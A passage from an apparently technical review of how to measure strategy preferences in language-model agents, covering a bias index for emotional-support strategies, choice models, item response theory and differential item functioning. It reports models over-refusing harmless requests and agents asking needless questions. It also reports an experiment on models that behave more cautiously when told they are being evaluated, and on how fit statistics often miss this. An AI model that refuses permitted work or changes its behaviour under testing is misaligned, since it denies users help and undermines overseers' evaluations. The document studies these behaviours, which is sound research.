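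The hidden reference may come from a model rather than from people. *Steering the Compass* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applied the index to eight strategies of cognitive behavioural therapy. Gemini 2.0 Flash wrote both sides of the conversations in the dataset and labelled the counsellor's turns, so an agent that guesses strategies in the same proportions as Gemini's labels scores 0. Models without further training leaned towards cognitive reframing and new thoughts, while the dataset consists mostly of listening and guidance. Among these models, Gemini 2.0 Flash matched 55.1% of the labels and the other five matched 33.5 to 40.2%, perhaps because the labels reflect Gemini's own tendencies.

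### The ceiling and how easily a model reaches it

An agent that always picks the same one of K strategies wins every game with it. After rescaling, that strategy has a score of K and the others have 0, so

B = √( ((K − 1)² + (K − 1)) / K ) = √(K − 1).

The highest possible value of B is 2.65 for eight strategies and 3.87 for sixteen, so comparing results across lists of different lengths requires first dividing B by the maximum for each list's length.

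The index is also less sensitive to neglect of a strategy than to overuse, because scores can fall only from 1 to 0 but can rise from 1 to K. An agent that never asks questions but otherwise guesses in the gold proportions has a B of 1/√(K − 1), or 0.38 with eight strategies, which is below LLaMA2-70B's. Someone whose supporter never asks them anything might still consider that a serious fault.

The ceiling is strictly a limit, since Newman's formula gives an infinite score to any strategy that wins all its games, even if it plays only one. If an agent correctly recognises all three turns that call for self-disclosure and wrongly uses it in a fourth, self-disclosure has one win and no losses, so B goes to the ceiling however well the agent does elsewhere.

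This may have happened in practice. Zhou and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B on ExTES, a dataset with sixteen strategies, and reported a B of 3.87, which is the ceiling to two decimals. The model's macro F1 shows that it didn't always choose the same strategy. An agent that uses only one strategy has an F1 of zero for the other fifteen, so its macro F1 can't exceed 6.25 out of 100. Qwen2.5-7B scored 13.57, so it must have used at least three strategies correctly some of the time. A B this close to the ceiling suggests that one strategy won many games and lost almost none.

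Newman keeps all scores finite by adding two imaginary games for each strategy against an average opponent, one won and one lost. An agent that always picks one of eight strategies would score 2.38 with ten turns per gold label and 2.62 with a hundred, so a small sample no longer produces the most extreme score.

### Moving the zero

To stop the label frequencies from setting the zero, an evaluator can divide each count by the number of turns with that gold label:

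uᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ / nⱼ.

Here uᵢⱼ is the rate at which the agent picks i when the label is j. For an agent that ignores the situation, uᵢⱼ equals qᵢ, so the scores are proportional to the share of its picks that goes to each strategy. B is now 0 for the uniform chooser and 0.37 for the agent that guesses in gold proportions on Kang and colleagues' test mix. The maximum is unchanged. In the hand-worked table, the scores become 1.92, 0.72 and 0.36, and B rises from 0.53 to 0.67, because reassurance had the most gold labels and the original index partly discounted the agent's overuse of it.

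Multiplying each uᵢⱼ by a chosen share rⱼ moves the zero to any other reference distribution r. An evaluator could use the strategy mix of experienced counsellors, even if the test set has a different one. None of these choices is neutral, but it is better to choose explicitly than to inherit a reference from whoever sampled the test turns. Reweighting also adds noise, because dividing by nⱼ gives a label with 20 turns the same weight as one with 500.

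### What older models of confusion do differently

Psychologists have analysed confusion tables for decades, often from experiments in which people identify briefly shown letters. Someone may report an E when shown an F because the letters look alike, or because they tend to say "E" when unsure. Researchers studying how alike the letters look sometimes remove the effect of this tendency. *Modelling normal and impaired letter recognition*, for example, averages the rate of reading E as F with the rate of reading F as E. The Bradley–Terry scores instead depend on the imbalance between the two directions, which averaging removes.

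The choice model that Duncan Luce published in 1963 estimates both. In the terms used here, it gives each strategy a response bias bᵢ and each pair a similarity sᵢⱼ, which is the same in both directions and equals 1 for a strategy with itself:

P(choose i when the label is j) = bᵢsᵢⱼ / Σₖ bₖsₖⱼ.

When the model fits, both quantities follow from the counts:

bᵢ/bⱼ = √( wᵢⱼwᵢᵢ / (wⱼᵢwⱼⱼ) )

sᵢⱼ = √( wᵢⱼwⱼᵢ / (wᵢᵢwⱼⱼ) ).

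In the hand-worked table, reassurance has 1.84 times the bias of questions, compared with a ratio of 2 for the Bradley–Terry scores. The similarity of the two strategies is 0.22, on a scale where 0 means the agent never confuses them and 1 means it doesn't tell them apart. Because the correct choices wᵢᵢ now count, the similarity would fall almost to zero if the agent made the same number of each mistake in 10,000 turns, reflecting how rare the confusions are.

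Luce's biases also don't depend on the label frequencies. Combining the formulas shows that bᵢ is proportional to √(pᵢwᵢᵢ), so anyone with the published scores and the number of correct choices per strategy can convert the scores into biases.

Both models assume quasi-symmetry, meaning that multiplying the table's rows and columns by suitable constants would make it symmetric. If this holds, multiplying the counts around a loop of any three strategies gives the same product in both directions. In the hand-worked table, 8 × 4 × 2 equals 4 × 2 × 8, so the property holds.

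When the property fails, one score per strategy can't describe the mistakes. For example, an agent might always reassure when it should ask, ask when it should suggest, and suggest when it should reassure. If the three labels are equally common, every strategy wins as often as it loses, so B is 0 even though the agent is wrong every time. An evaluator who reports B should therefore also report how well the Bradley–Terry model fits.

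### Are models better at the strategies they prefer?

Kang and colleagues compared each strategy's preference score with its F1 score in eight models from 2023. The correlations ranged from 0.60 for LLaMA2-7B to 0.94 for Mistral-7B, and the researchers suggest that a high preference for a strategy leads to high proficiency in it.

Much of this correlation is built into the measures. For an agent that ignores the situation, with nᵢ and qᵢ now both written as shares, precision is nᵢ and recall is qᵢ, so

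F1ᵢ = 2nᵢqᵢ / (nᵢ + qᵢ).

For a given nᵢ, both the Bradley–Terry index and the preference score qᵢ/nᵢ increase with qᵢ. An agent that used each strategy as often as LLaMA2-70B did, but at random moments, would show a correlation of 0.75. LLaMA2-70B's published correlation is 0.77. With GPT-4's strategy shares, random timing would give 0.96, compared with a published 0.82. The GPT-4 comparison is rougher because the shares and the published correlation come from different prompts.

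The built-in correlation is negative for a uniform chooser, since rare labels get the highest scores and the lowest F1. But for models with skews like these, we would expect a correlation of about 0.8 even if preference and skill were unrelated. To find a link between the two, researchers would need a measure of skill that doesn't rise just because the agent uses a strategy more. The item response models in the next section are meant to provide one.

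### Attempts to lower the index

Kang and colleagues tried two kinds of remedy on ChatGPT and LLaMA2-70B. The first kind used only the model itself, which revised its own reply (Direct-Refine), criticised the reply before revising it (Self-Refine), or described the person's emotional state before answering. The second kind added outside input: commonsense inferences from another program, four worked examples in the prompt, or a strategy chosen by a separate planner. The planner was a LLaMA2-7B model trained on ESConv labels, with equal numbers of examples for each strategy.

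| Method | ChatGPT: macro F1 | ChatGPT: B | LLaMA2-70B: macro F1 | LLaMA2-70B: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 13.50 | 1.38 | 14.55 | 0.47 |
| Direct-Refine | 13.40 | 1.60 | 13.17 | 0.59 |
| Self-Refine | 12.37 | 1.53 | 13.15 | 0.55 |
| Emotional state first | 9.55 | 1.56 | 12.73 | 0.53 |
| Commonsense inferences | 12.78 | 0.95 | 14.53 | 0.51 |
| Four examples | 16.91 | 0.82 | 15.14 | 0.44 |
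| Trained planner | 21.09 | 0.36 | 21.09 | 0.36 |

The planner made all the choices, so its figures are the same for both models. They describe the planner and don't show that either large model lost its preference.

With more than eight examples in the prompt, ChatGPT's B rose again as the model chose "others" more often. The index is very sensitive to that category because only 2.6% of gold labels were "others". An agent that chose it in 10% of turns would be using it at nearly four times the reference rate.

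The researchers also asked whether a lower B means better support. Raters found the planner's replies more satisfying than ChatGPT's unaided replies in 61.1% of comparisons and less satisfying in 25.0%. But the planner had also raised macro F1 by more than half, so better strategy choices may explain the result. The fairest test in the data compares Self-Refine with the commonsense inferences, which had similar macro F1 (12.37 and 12.78) but very different B (1.53 and 0.95). Raters preferred the two methods' replies to the unaided ones at nearly the same rate (50.5% and 52.1%). They preferred Self-Refine's replies about twice as often as the unaided ones, even though Self-Refine had increased B. On this evidence, B by itself predicts little about how satisfying a reply will seem.

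Zhou and colleagues built a remedy into training. They fine-tuned a model on recorded replies, then trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. The reward for each dialogue was the share of ten sampled answers that used the gold strategy, plus a term based on the entropy of the ten choices. This term favored consistent choices if at least one answer used the gold strategy, and varied choices if none did, in the hope that the model would find the right one.

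| Model and method, on the ESConv test sets | Macro F1 | B |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain prompt | 8.13 | 2.22 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, two examples | 12.41 | 1.19 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 22.10 | 1.79 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 26.26 | 1.73 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy and entropy reward | 26.16 | 1.12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, plain prompt | 7.59 | 2.34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, two examples | 12.61 | 0.81 |
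| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned | 21.79 | 1.30 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning | 22.69 | 1.27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy and entropy reward | 24.27 | 1.03 |

Fine-tuning greatly increased accuracy, but its effect on B depends on the comparison. In both models, B was lower after fine-tuning than with a plain prompt but higher than with two examples. Compared with Self-Refine, it was higher for Qwen2.5-7B and slightly lower for Llama-3.1-8B. The new reward lowered B below its fine-tuned level in both models. For Qwen2.5-7B, it did so without improving macro F1 over ordinary reinforcement learning. This fits the way the reward works, because spreading the choices on dialogues the model gets wrong makes the mistakes less lopsided and lowers B even if none of those choices becomes right. On ExTES, the new reward lowered B by only 0.01 and 0.02 compared with ordinary reinforcement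 learning.

### Why the studies disagree

Self-refinement raised B in Kang and colleagues' experiments, but in Zhou and colleagues' it lowered B from 2.22 to 1.16 for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.34 to 1.36 for Llama-3.1-8B. In *DecoupledESC* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025), it lowered B from 2.17 to 1.45 for Qwen2.5-7B but raised it from 1.03 to 1.68 for Llama-3.1-8B.

The starting points may explain this. In all six cases, B rose if it began below 1.4 and fell if it began above 2.1. A model close to the ceiling of 2.65 has little room to become more skewed, so almost any change to its choices will lower the index. Although both later studies used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ESConv dialogues, B began at 1.03 in one and 2.34 in the other. Differences in prompts and test turns evidently affect B as much as most of the remedies do.

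Fine-tuned models differ even more. Zhou and colleagues' two models had B values of 1.79 and 1.30, while Zhang and colleagues' versions of the same models had 0.31 and 0.26, with only slightly lower macro F1. The hidden reference probably accounts for much of this gap. Both groups trained on ESConv, where "others" makes up about 18% of labels. Zhang and colleagues also tested on a random part of ESConv, but Zhou and colleagues used Kang and colleagues' test sets, where "others" makes up 2.6%. An agent that had learned only ESConv's label frequencies would score about 0 on the first test and 1.28 on the second. The two groups also trained their models differently, so the label mix may not explain all of the gap.

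The index also varies by chance. Zhang and colleagues checked whether their preference scores were stable across four random subsets of 500 turns. Questions and suggestions scored above 1 in all four, and reassurance and information scored below 1, so the direction of those preferences looks real. But the score for restatement ranged from 0.45 to 1.04, and the index calculated from the published scores was 0.36, 0.30, 0.28 and 0.48 in the four subsets. A difference of 0.1 between two models tested on a few hundred turns could easily be noise.

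## Separating preference from ability with item response models

Item response models can separate an agent's skill at a strategy from its preference for that strategy, whereas preference scores and F1 scores mix the two. However, psychometricians designed most of these models to measure ability, and an ability estimate can hide a preference.

### What right-or-wrong scoring leaves out

The usual starting point is the *two-parameter logistic model*, or 2PL. It gives agent i an ability θᵢ, and it gives item j a difficulty bⱼ and a discrimination aⱼ:

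P(agent i gets item j right) = 1 / (1 + e^(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ))).

An item's difficulty is the ability at which an agent succeeds half the time, and its discrimination is how steeply the success rate rises with ability around that point. On an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1, agents with abilities of 1 and −1 succeed 73% and 27% of the time. With a discrimination of 2, they succeed 88% and 12% of the time, so the item separates them better.

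The 2PL uses a table of ones and zeros, which doesn't record what an agent did when it was wrong. Two agents might miss the same ten turns that call for a question, one because it always reassures and the other because it always makes suggestions. Their scores on those turns are identical, so no analysis of those scores can tell the two agents apart.

If there are only two strategies, a miss reveals which one the agent chose, but a single ability score still can't represent a preference between them. Suppose one agent is right in 95% of the turns that call for reassurance and 73% of those that call for a question, while another agent has the reverse pattern. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (2026) points out that in the 2PL, the agent with the higher ability has the better chance on every item. The 2PL can therefore only give these two agents about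 the same ability, which leaves their opposite patterns unexplained. The LSIRM also places agents and items as points on a map, and success depends partly on the distance between them. The map can show that certain items suit certain agents, but someone still has to work out whether a strategy is the reason.

### A separate curve for each option

In 1972, the psychometrician R. Darrell Bock published the *nominal response model*, which gives every option k on item j its own slope aⱼₖ and intercept cⱼₖ:

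P(agent i picks k) = e^(aⱼₖθᵢ + cⱼₖ) / Σₗ e^(aⱼₗθᵢ + cⱼₗ).

Each option has an intercept, which is its basic appeal, and a slope, which is how that appeal changes with ability. The right option normally has the steepest slope. A wrong option can gain appeal and then lose it as ability rises, because agents with partial knowledge choose it and more able agents don't.

Bock's model has one trait per test-taker, so two agents of equal ability should make the same choices on average. *A Cumulative Ordered Spike-and-Slab Prior for Adaptive Dimension Selection* (2025) gives a version with several traits. If each of those traits is a preference for one strategy, the formula can take a simple form:

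P(agent i picks k) = e^(mⱼₖ + βᵢₖ) / Σₗ e^(mⱼₗ + βᵢₗ),

where mⱼₖ is the merit of strategy k in situation j and βᵢₖ is the agent's preference for it. Both are on the log-odds scale, and only differences between strategies matter.

Suppose an agent has a preference of 1 for reassurance over questions. When the two strategies have equal merit, the agent reassures 73% of the time instead of 50%, which does no harm. When reassurance is worse by 2, the agent still picks it 27% of the time, compared with 12% for an agent without the preference, so the preference adds 15 percentage points of mistakes. When reassurance is better by 2, the preference raises the agent's rate of correct choices from 88% to 95%. Over an equal mix of the last two situations, the agent is right 84% of the time instead of 88%.

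The preference causes fewer wrong choices when the strategies' merits are far apart. If reassurance is worse by 4, the preference raises its use only from 1.8% to 4.7%. However, merit on this scale measures how strongly the situation affects an agent's choices, not how much harm a wrong choice does.

Ability can enter the same formula as a multiplier on merit, so that the appeal of each strategy is θᵢmⱼₖ + βᵢₖ. Agents with higher ability respond more strongly to the situation, and an agent with an ability of 0 ignores it. The table shows how often four agents would choose reassurance.

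| Agent | Reassurance worse by 2 | Equal merit | Reassurance better by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability 1, no preference | 12% | 50% | 88% |
| Ability 1, preference 1 | 27% | 73% | 95% |
| Ability ½, no preference | 27% | 50% | 73% |
| Ability 2, preference 1 | 5% | 73% | 99% |

The second and third agents wrongly reassure at the same rate, one because of a preference and the other because it responds weakly to the situation. A test with only turns that call for questions cannot distinguish them. Separating preference from ability requires turns where the strategies have equal merit or where the favoured strategy is the better choice. The fourth agent has the same preference as the second but makes far fewer mistakes, so making an agent more sensitive to the situation can remove most of the harm without changing its preference.

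Ability in this sense also avoids the built-in correlation that affected Kang and colleagues' comparison of preference and skill. Agent B from the opening example, which reassured in 60% of turns whatever the person wrote, has an ability of 0 and a preference of ln(60/20), or 1.10, for reassurance over each alternative. Agent A has the same overall shares but a very high ability. The model cannot estimate Agent A's preference, because the agent never made a mistake and any moderate preference would fit its choices equally well.

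Luce's choice model, which the previous section applied to a confusion table, is a simplified case in which every turn with the same gold label has the same merits. The preference is the logarithm of Luce's response bias. In the hand-worked table, reassurance had 1.84 times the response bias of questions, which gives a preference of ln 1.84 = 0.61 for reassurance over questions.

The share a given preference produces also depends on the length of the list. With equal merits, an agent with a preference of 1 for one strategy over all the others picks it 73% of the time from two options, 58% from three and 28% from eight. The formula also assumes that the odds between two strategies don't depend on what else is on the list. This is doubtful when two strategies are nearly the same, such as "affirmation" and "reassurance", because they would mostly take choices from each other.

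### A bias that every agent shares disappears

If researchers estimate the merits from the agents' own choices, they can't measure a preference that all the agents share. When agents have equal ability, adding 1 to every agent's preference for reassurance and subtracting 1 from reassurance's merit on every item leaves all the choice probabilities unchanged, so more data can't separate the preference from the merit.

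If three agents choose between asking a question and offering reassurance in turns where both are equally good, and their true preferences for reassurance are 0.5, 1 and 1.5, they will reassure 62%, 73% and 82% of the time. These choices alone can't separate a shared preference for reassurance from its merit, so software typically sets the average preference to zero. It would report preferences of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, and a merit of 1 for reassurance. The first agent would appear to avoid reassurance even though it favours it.

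The 2PL has similar ambiguities that do little harm. Doubling every ability and difficulty while halving every discrimination changes no prediction, and Qu, Heng and colleagues (2026) note in *An Interpretable and Scalable Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models* that flipping signs can also give the same predictions. Researchers fix a zero, a unit and a direction, and the ranking of agents stays the same. For preferences, however, the choice of zero determines whether an agent counts as favouring reassurance at all.

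To detect a bias that models share, researchers have to set the options' merits independently of the models' choices. They can do this by using interchangeable options, which have equal merit by design. In Blankenstein and colleagues' experiment, five of the seven models tended to favour the same tools. If the merits had been estimated freely from those choices, the favoured tools would have looked better than the others.

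Expert panels can also be used to estimate the merits of each strategy. If 60% of experts would reassure in a turn and 40% would ask a question, the experts' log-odds of reassuring are ln(60/40), or 0.41. An agent that reassures 80% of the time in such turns has log-odds of 1.39, so its preference for reassuring is the difference, 0.98. This method can't detect a preference that the experts share with the agent.

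### Comparing agents of equal ability

Researchers can still look for differences between agents when they can't control the merits of the strategies. Differential item functioning, the method of matching before comparing introduced in the opening section, works for groups of AI models as it does for groups of students. The common Mantel–Haenszel procedure sorts test-takers into ability bands, compares the groups within each band and pools the results.

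Here is an invented example for a single turn, with 100 agents from each of two developers.

| Ability band | Developer X: reassure / ask | Developer Y: reassure / ask | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 30 / 20 | 20 / 30 | 2.25 |
| Higher | 10 / 40 | 5 / 45 | 2.25 |

If A, B, C and D are the four counts in a band from left to right, and N is their total, the pooled odds ratio is

α = Σ(AD/N) / Σ(BC/N) = (9 + 4.5) / (4 + 2) = 2.25.

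At equal ability, X's agents have 2.25 times the odds of reassuring. Zeinfeld, Strugatski and colleagues treat ratios between 0.67 and 1.5 as negligible, and ratios of at least 2 or at most 0.5 as large, in *Identifying Items on Which Humans and Chatbots Diverge Using Differential Item Functioning*. By that standard this would be a large difference, though it doesn't show which developer's agents are closer to the right rate.

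The procedure depends on matching the agents correctly. Wallin and Huang's 2026 review, *Differential Item Functioning* (which has the same title as the textbook chapter cited earlier), gives an example of a test with five items. Three are fair, and the other two favour one group by 0.6 and 0.8 on the log-odds scale. If an analyst wrongly assumes that the item with the 0.8 bias is fair, the estimate of that group's average ability rises by 0.8, the three fair items appear biased against it by 0.8, and the model fits the data equally well. According to *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items* (2021), a shift of this kind, common to all items, is the only ambiguity in a standard model with at least three items and large groups. One way to resolve it is to choose the solution with the smallest sum of absolute item biases. This recovers the true biases in Wallin and Huang's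 example because most of the items are fair.

A strategy preference can break that rule, because it affects every item on which the strategy is an option. Suppose a test has 60 turns that call for reassurance and 40 that call for a question, and one developer's agents have a preference of 1 for reassurance but no extra ability. If the evaluator scores only right and wrong, the agents' log-odds of being right rise by 1 on the 60 turns and fall by 1 on the 40. The version with the smallest total bias, in absolute size, gives these agents an extra 1 of ability, no bias on the 60 turns and a bias of −2 on the 40. The preference for reassurance then looks like higher ability combined with a weakness at asking questions. Recording which strategy the agent chose, as in the invented table, avoids this particular confusion.

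Real tests contain many items that behave differently between groups. Zeinfeld and colleagues compared six chatbots with school students on a 22-item chemistry test. The Mantel–Haenszel procedure flagged 17 items, and a logistic regression with a minimum effect size flagged 10. I wouldn't put much trust in either count, because the score on the remaining items is a poor basis for matching when most items differ. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) found significant differences from English on an average of 48.3% of the items in MGSM, a multilingual mathematics test. Both studies concern correct answers rather than strategy choice.

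Refusing a request is also a strategy, however, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to it. The researchers used HarmBench, a set of harmful requests that a model passes by refusing. They sorted 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models into three bands by overall refusal score, and simulated 5,000 tables with no difference between developers to see how large a gap chance could produce. Some items still showed a gap between the developers, but most of these gaps disappeared when the researchers matched models on refusals of the same kind of request, such as direct requests or requests for copyrighted text.

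The likely explanation is that two models can reach the same overall score by refusing different things. The study's other results support this. A 2PL with one refusal trait gave held-out responses a typical probability of about 0.63, compared with 0.77 for a statistical model with separate traits for direct, contextual and copyright requests. But matching by kind of request could also remove a real difference between developers, and groups of 21 and 11 are small for ruling out such a difference.

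### What the 2026 studies measured

None of the larger 2026 studies estimates preferences for a named list of strategies with each strategy's merit set by an outside standard. A poker study and a study of safety benchmarks come closest, because their items are about actions. The most relevant tool comes from work on multiple-choice questions.

Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, fitted an extended nominal model, which they call LLM-NRM, to 189 language models and 31,554 questions. They recorded the probability that each model gave to every option, then added terms for habits that have nothing to do with knowledge. For a given model i, the appeal of option k on item j is

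uᵢⱼₖ = sᵢ(aⱼₖθᵢ + cⱼₖ + δᵢₖ).

The sharpness sᵢ stretches or shrinks all the differences in appeal, and δᵢₖ is the model's preference for the position in which the option appears, such as A or B. A further term handles guessing. It mixes these appeals with a fallback pattern ρᵢₖ, which also consists of leanings towards positions:

(1 − Gᵢⱼ)uᵢⱼₖ + Gᵢⱼρᵢₖ.

The weight Gᵢⱼ lies between 0 and 1 and grows as the item gets harder relative to the model's ability.

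If the index k stood for strategies instead of positions, δᵢₖ would be a strategy preference. The sharpness term would also be useful, because sampling temperature changes how often an agent picks its favourite strategy without changing which strategies it leans towards. Doubling the temperature halves all the model's log-odds, so an agent that picks its favourite 73% of the time would pick it only 62% of the time. Evaluators who compare preferences should therefore keep the temperature fixed or model its effect.

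LLM-NRM predicted the chosen option correctly in 70.7% of held-out cases, compared with 67.0% for the better version of Bock's original model and 64.3% for the best right-or-wrong model. On average, knowing which wrong option a model chose roughly doubled the information an item gave about that model's ability. This is a good reason to record which strategy an agent chose on every turn, even when the goal is only to measure ability.

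The position preferences are harder to interpret. Removing the position term lowered accuracy by only 0.14 percentage points, removing the sharpness term lowered it by 0.28, and removing the fallback term lowered it by 0.16. Removing all three lowered it by 5 points. These figures suggest that the terms can largely substitute for one another, although Fei and colleagues describe them as complementary. A preference for option A could show up in δ or in ρ, so neither estimate alone is a reliable measure of it.

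A position preference shared by all 189 models would also mostly end up in the options' intercepts. If the questions list their options in random order, no position should have more merit than another on average, so any difference between positions in the average intercepts must come from the models. This way of separating preference from merit doesn't work for strategies, because reassurance may be the best choice more often than asking a question.

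In *Evaluating LLMs as Poker Players*, Sattiraju tested seven models on 11,000 poker situations for which a solver had computed the recommended action. The benchmark, PokerBench, records that action but not the value of the alternatives, so it can't be used to measure how much worse a wrong choice is. Sattiraju scored each choice as right or wrong, then estimated four abilities for each model, one each for situations where the recommended action was to fold, check, call or bet.

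Qwen2.5-7B had the highest estimate in the table for calling and the lowest of the seven models for each of the other actions. It was right in only 27.0% of situations overall. Sattiraju explains that the model tends to call indiscriminately, so it is right whenever calling is right. Its high estimate for calling therefore reflects a preference rather than an ability, as does the perfect recall of an agent that always reassures. The pattern across actions reveals this preference, but a nominal model fitted to the actions themselves would measure it directly.

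The evidence that four abilities fit better than one is weaker than it looks. The average log-likelihood of held-out responses rose from −0.883 with one ability to −0.601 with four. However, the one-ability model did worse than giving every response a 50% chance of being right, which would score −0.693. It had probably overfitted, since there were only seven responses per item. Sattiraju also tried a division into eight poker skills, and randomly shuffling one set of those labels kept about half of the improvement in fit. The real labels still fit better than all 20 shuffles, so they carry some information.

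### Refusal strictness as a preference

In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 192 models on eight safety benchmarks. They fitted a 2PL model to each benchmark, then looked for common factors in the ability estimates of the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three from the data.

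The first factor looks much like a strategy preference. It combines benchmarks that reward refusing harmful requests with one that rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and a similar test tended to do badly on the harmless requests, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77.

The worked case above shows how this can happen. Suppose refusal is better by 2 for harmful requests and worse by 2 for harmless ones. A model with a preference of 1 for refusing will refuse 95% of the harmful requests and answer 73% of the harmless ones. A model with a preference of −1 will refuse 73% of the harmful requests and answer 95% of the harmless ones. The two rates are therefore negatively correlated across models that differ only in preference, and positively correlated across models that differ only in ability. The strong negative correlation suggests that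 on these benchmarks the models differed more in how readily they refuse than in how well they recognise harm.

An experiment that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues designed to detect models that change their behaviour during tests also supports this reading. They told models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible, then gave them 196 HarmBench requests. When the instruction applied to every request, the median estimated ability rose by 1.69, which multiplies the odds of passing an item of average discrimination by about 5. This rise in the 2PL estimate mainly reflects more refusals, because the instruction can't have taught the models much about harm.

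Checking how well the 2PL fits each model would often miss such a change. The researchers used a *person-fit* statistic, which measures how unlikely a model's pattern of responses is given its estimated ability, with a cutoff that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models. When the instruction applied only to certain requests, the statistic flagged at least 80% of runs under every wording. It flagged fewer runs when the instruction applied to all requests, because a preference that affects all items in the same way looks like ordinary ability. In that case, it flagged 18 to 20% of runs under two of the three wordings and 70% under the third.

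### Few agents and many items

Human tests often have thousands of test-takers and a few dozen items. AI benchmarks tend to have many items and few models, which makes the items' properties hard to estimate. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) examined this problem by simulating data from known abilities and item properties based on six benchmarks. The simulations covered 18,000 conditions with three item response models and four estimation methods. Classical estimation methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. Faster methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few AI models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve.

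Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, reports from that work that item properties are hard to recover with 30 test-takers, and that researchers should simulate data from their own fitted model to see whether the method recovers the values they put in. The same check would be useful for strategy preferences. An evaluator could simulate agents with known preferences and see whether the whole analysis recovers them.

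Other studies ran into the same difficulties with real data. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split their models in half and picked the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in the first half. In the second half, those items kept only 38% of their estimated discrimination. Mild prior assumptions about plausible values raised this to 76%. Qu and colleagues had 2,211 models, far more than most studies, but the standard package mirt still failed to converge on four of six benchmarks. A faster package, py-irt, was markedly less accurate in their simulations. Qu and colleagues were promoting their own method, but their finding still calls for some caution about Stewart and colleagues' estimates for single items, which come from py-irt.

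Running each model many times doesn't solve the shortage of test-takers. Takayama and Shimizu (2026) point out in *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* that repeated queries reduce noise but don't add test-takers, and that related models may not be independent either. Zeinfeld and colleagues treated 20 runs of each of six chatbots as 120 artificial students. To check for false alarms, they replaced the chatbots with random samples of real students. Those students were all different people, so the check can't reveal errors caused by counting the same chatbot 20 times.

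The 2PL also assumes that once ability is known, a response to one item carries no information about the response to another. Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *AI Cartography*, found evidence against this assumption in leaderboard data from more than 4,000 models. If ten items in a benchmark test much the same thing, the 2PL's estimates will seem more precise than they are.

Scaffolds further complicate the measurement of agents. Bulut split coding agents' ability into parts for the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing. On the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, the model accounted for 53% of the variance, the scaffold for 38% and the pairing for 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, which makes the effects of model and scaffold hard to separate. Among 35 runs where models and scaffolds did overlap, the model accounted for 81%, the scaffold for 14% (interval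 2 to 39%) and the pairing for 5%. A strategy preference could be split the same way, as long as the evaluator runs several models in each of several scaffolds.

Measuring preferences is in one respect easier than calibrating a benchmark. If the merits come from outside, there are no item properties to estimate, and the evaluator can study a single agent. With a preference of 1 and n independent choices between two equally good strategies, the standard error of the estimate is about

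1 / √(n × 0.73 × 0.27).

For 200 choices the standard error is 0.16, so the 95% interval runs from about 0.7 to 1.3. If the favourite is worse by 4, the evaluator would need more than four times as many choices for the same precision, because the logistic curve is nearly flat there. A test of preference should therefore consist mostly of choices between similarly good options, with enough choices where one option is clearly better to estimate the agent's ability.

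## Models in which too much or too little of a tendency causes failure

In the ability models of the last section, more ability never lowers an agent's chance of success, but an agent can fail by being either too cautious or not cautious enough. *Ambig-DS* (Stoisser, Boubnovski Martell et al., 2026) gave five agents two versions of each data-science task, one complete and one missing either the quantity to predict or the scoring rule. The agents could ask one question before starting. Under a permissive prompt, they often asked needless questions about complete tasks. In the tasks about which quantity to predict, 88% of Claude Haiku 4.5's needless questions were about style. Under a conservative prompt, GPT-5.4 never asked for the missing scoring rule and carried on without it.

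### Peaked models in human testing

Psychologists met the same problem when they measured attitudes and personality. A recluse and a very sociable person would both disagree with the statement "I am about as sociable as most people". *Modeling Ordinal Survey Data with Unfolding Models* (Lei and Rodriguez, 2026) describes this as disagreeing "from below" and "from above". Models that allow for both kinds of disagreement are called *ideal-point* or *unfolding* models. *Fitting item response unfolding models to Likert-scale data using mirt in R* explains that agreement in these models peaks where the person's trait level equals the statement's location on the same scale.

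*Ideal Point Modeling of Non-cognitive Constructs* (Tay and Ng, 2018) compares ability items to hurdles, which people clear if they have enough ability. With a personality statement, people judge whether it matches them. Peaked models became less popular because researchers found a simpler method of dropping statements from the middle of the scale, reversing the scores at one end and adding up the scores.

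That shortcut can hide the harm caused by too much of a tendency. Tay and Ng report a review of research on whether very conscientious people do worse at their jobs than moderately conscientious ones. Just under half of the studies found this curved relationship, and all of those studies used ordinary scoring. In data from consulting firms, ideal-point scoring showed a curve for every measure of job performance, while two kinds of ordinary scoring showed one for 37.5% and 75% of the measures. But in simulations, ideal-point scoring also showed curves in data that had none, so a peaked model needs supporting evidence too.

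The most popular unfolding model, the GGUM, is symmetrical, so a person one unit above the peak agrees as often as a person one unit below it. Lei and Rodriguez doubt that real items are this symmetrical, and they propose a model in which the two sides of the peak can differ.

### Multiplying two curves

Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, apply the idea to whether an AI model succeeds at a task. They give each agent a level θ on a tendency, usually between −3 and 3, with 0 as neutral. Each item has a lower limit l and an upper limit u, which enclose its ideal band. The chance of success is the product of two logistic curves, each written σ:

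P = A × σ(s(θ − l)) × σ(s(u − θ)).

The first curve approaches zero when the agent has too little of the tendency, and the second does so when it has too much. If r is half the width of the band and a is the item's starting slope, the adjusted slope s and height A are

s = a + e^(1/r) − 1

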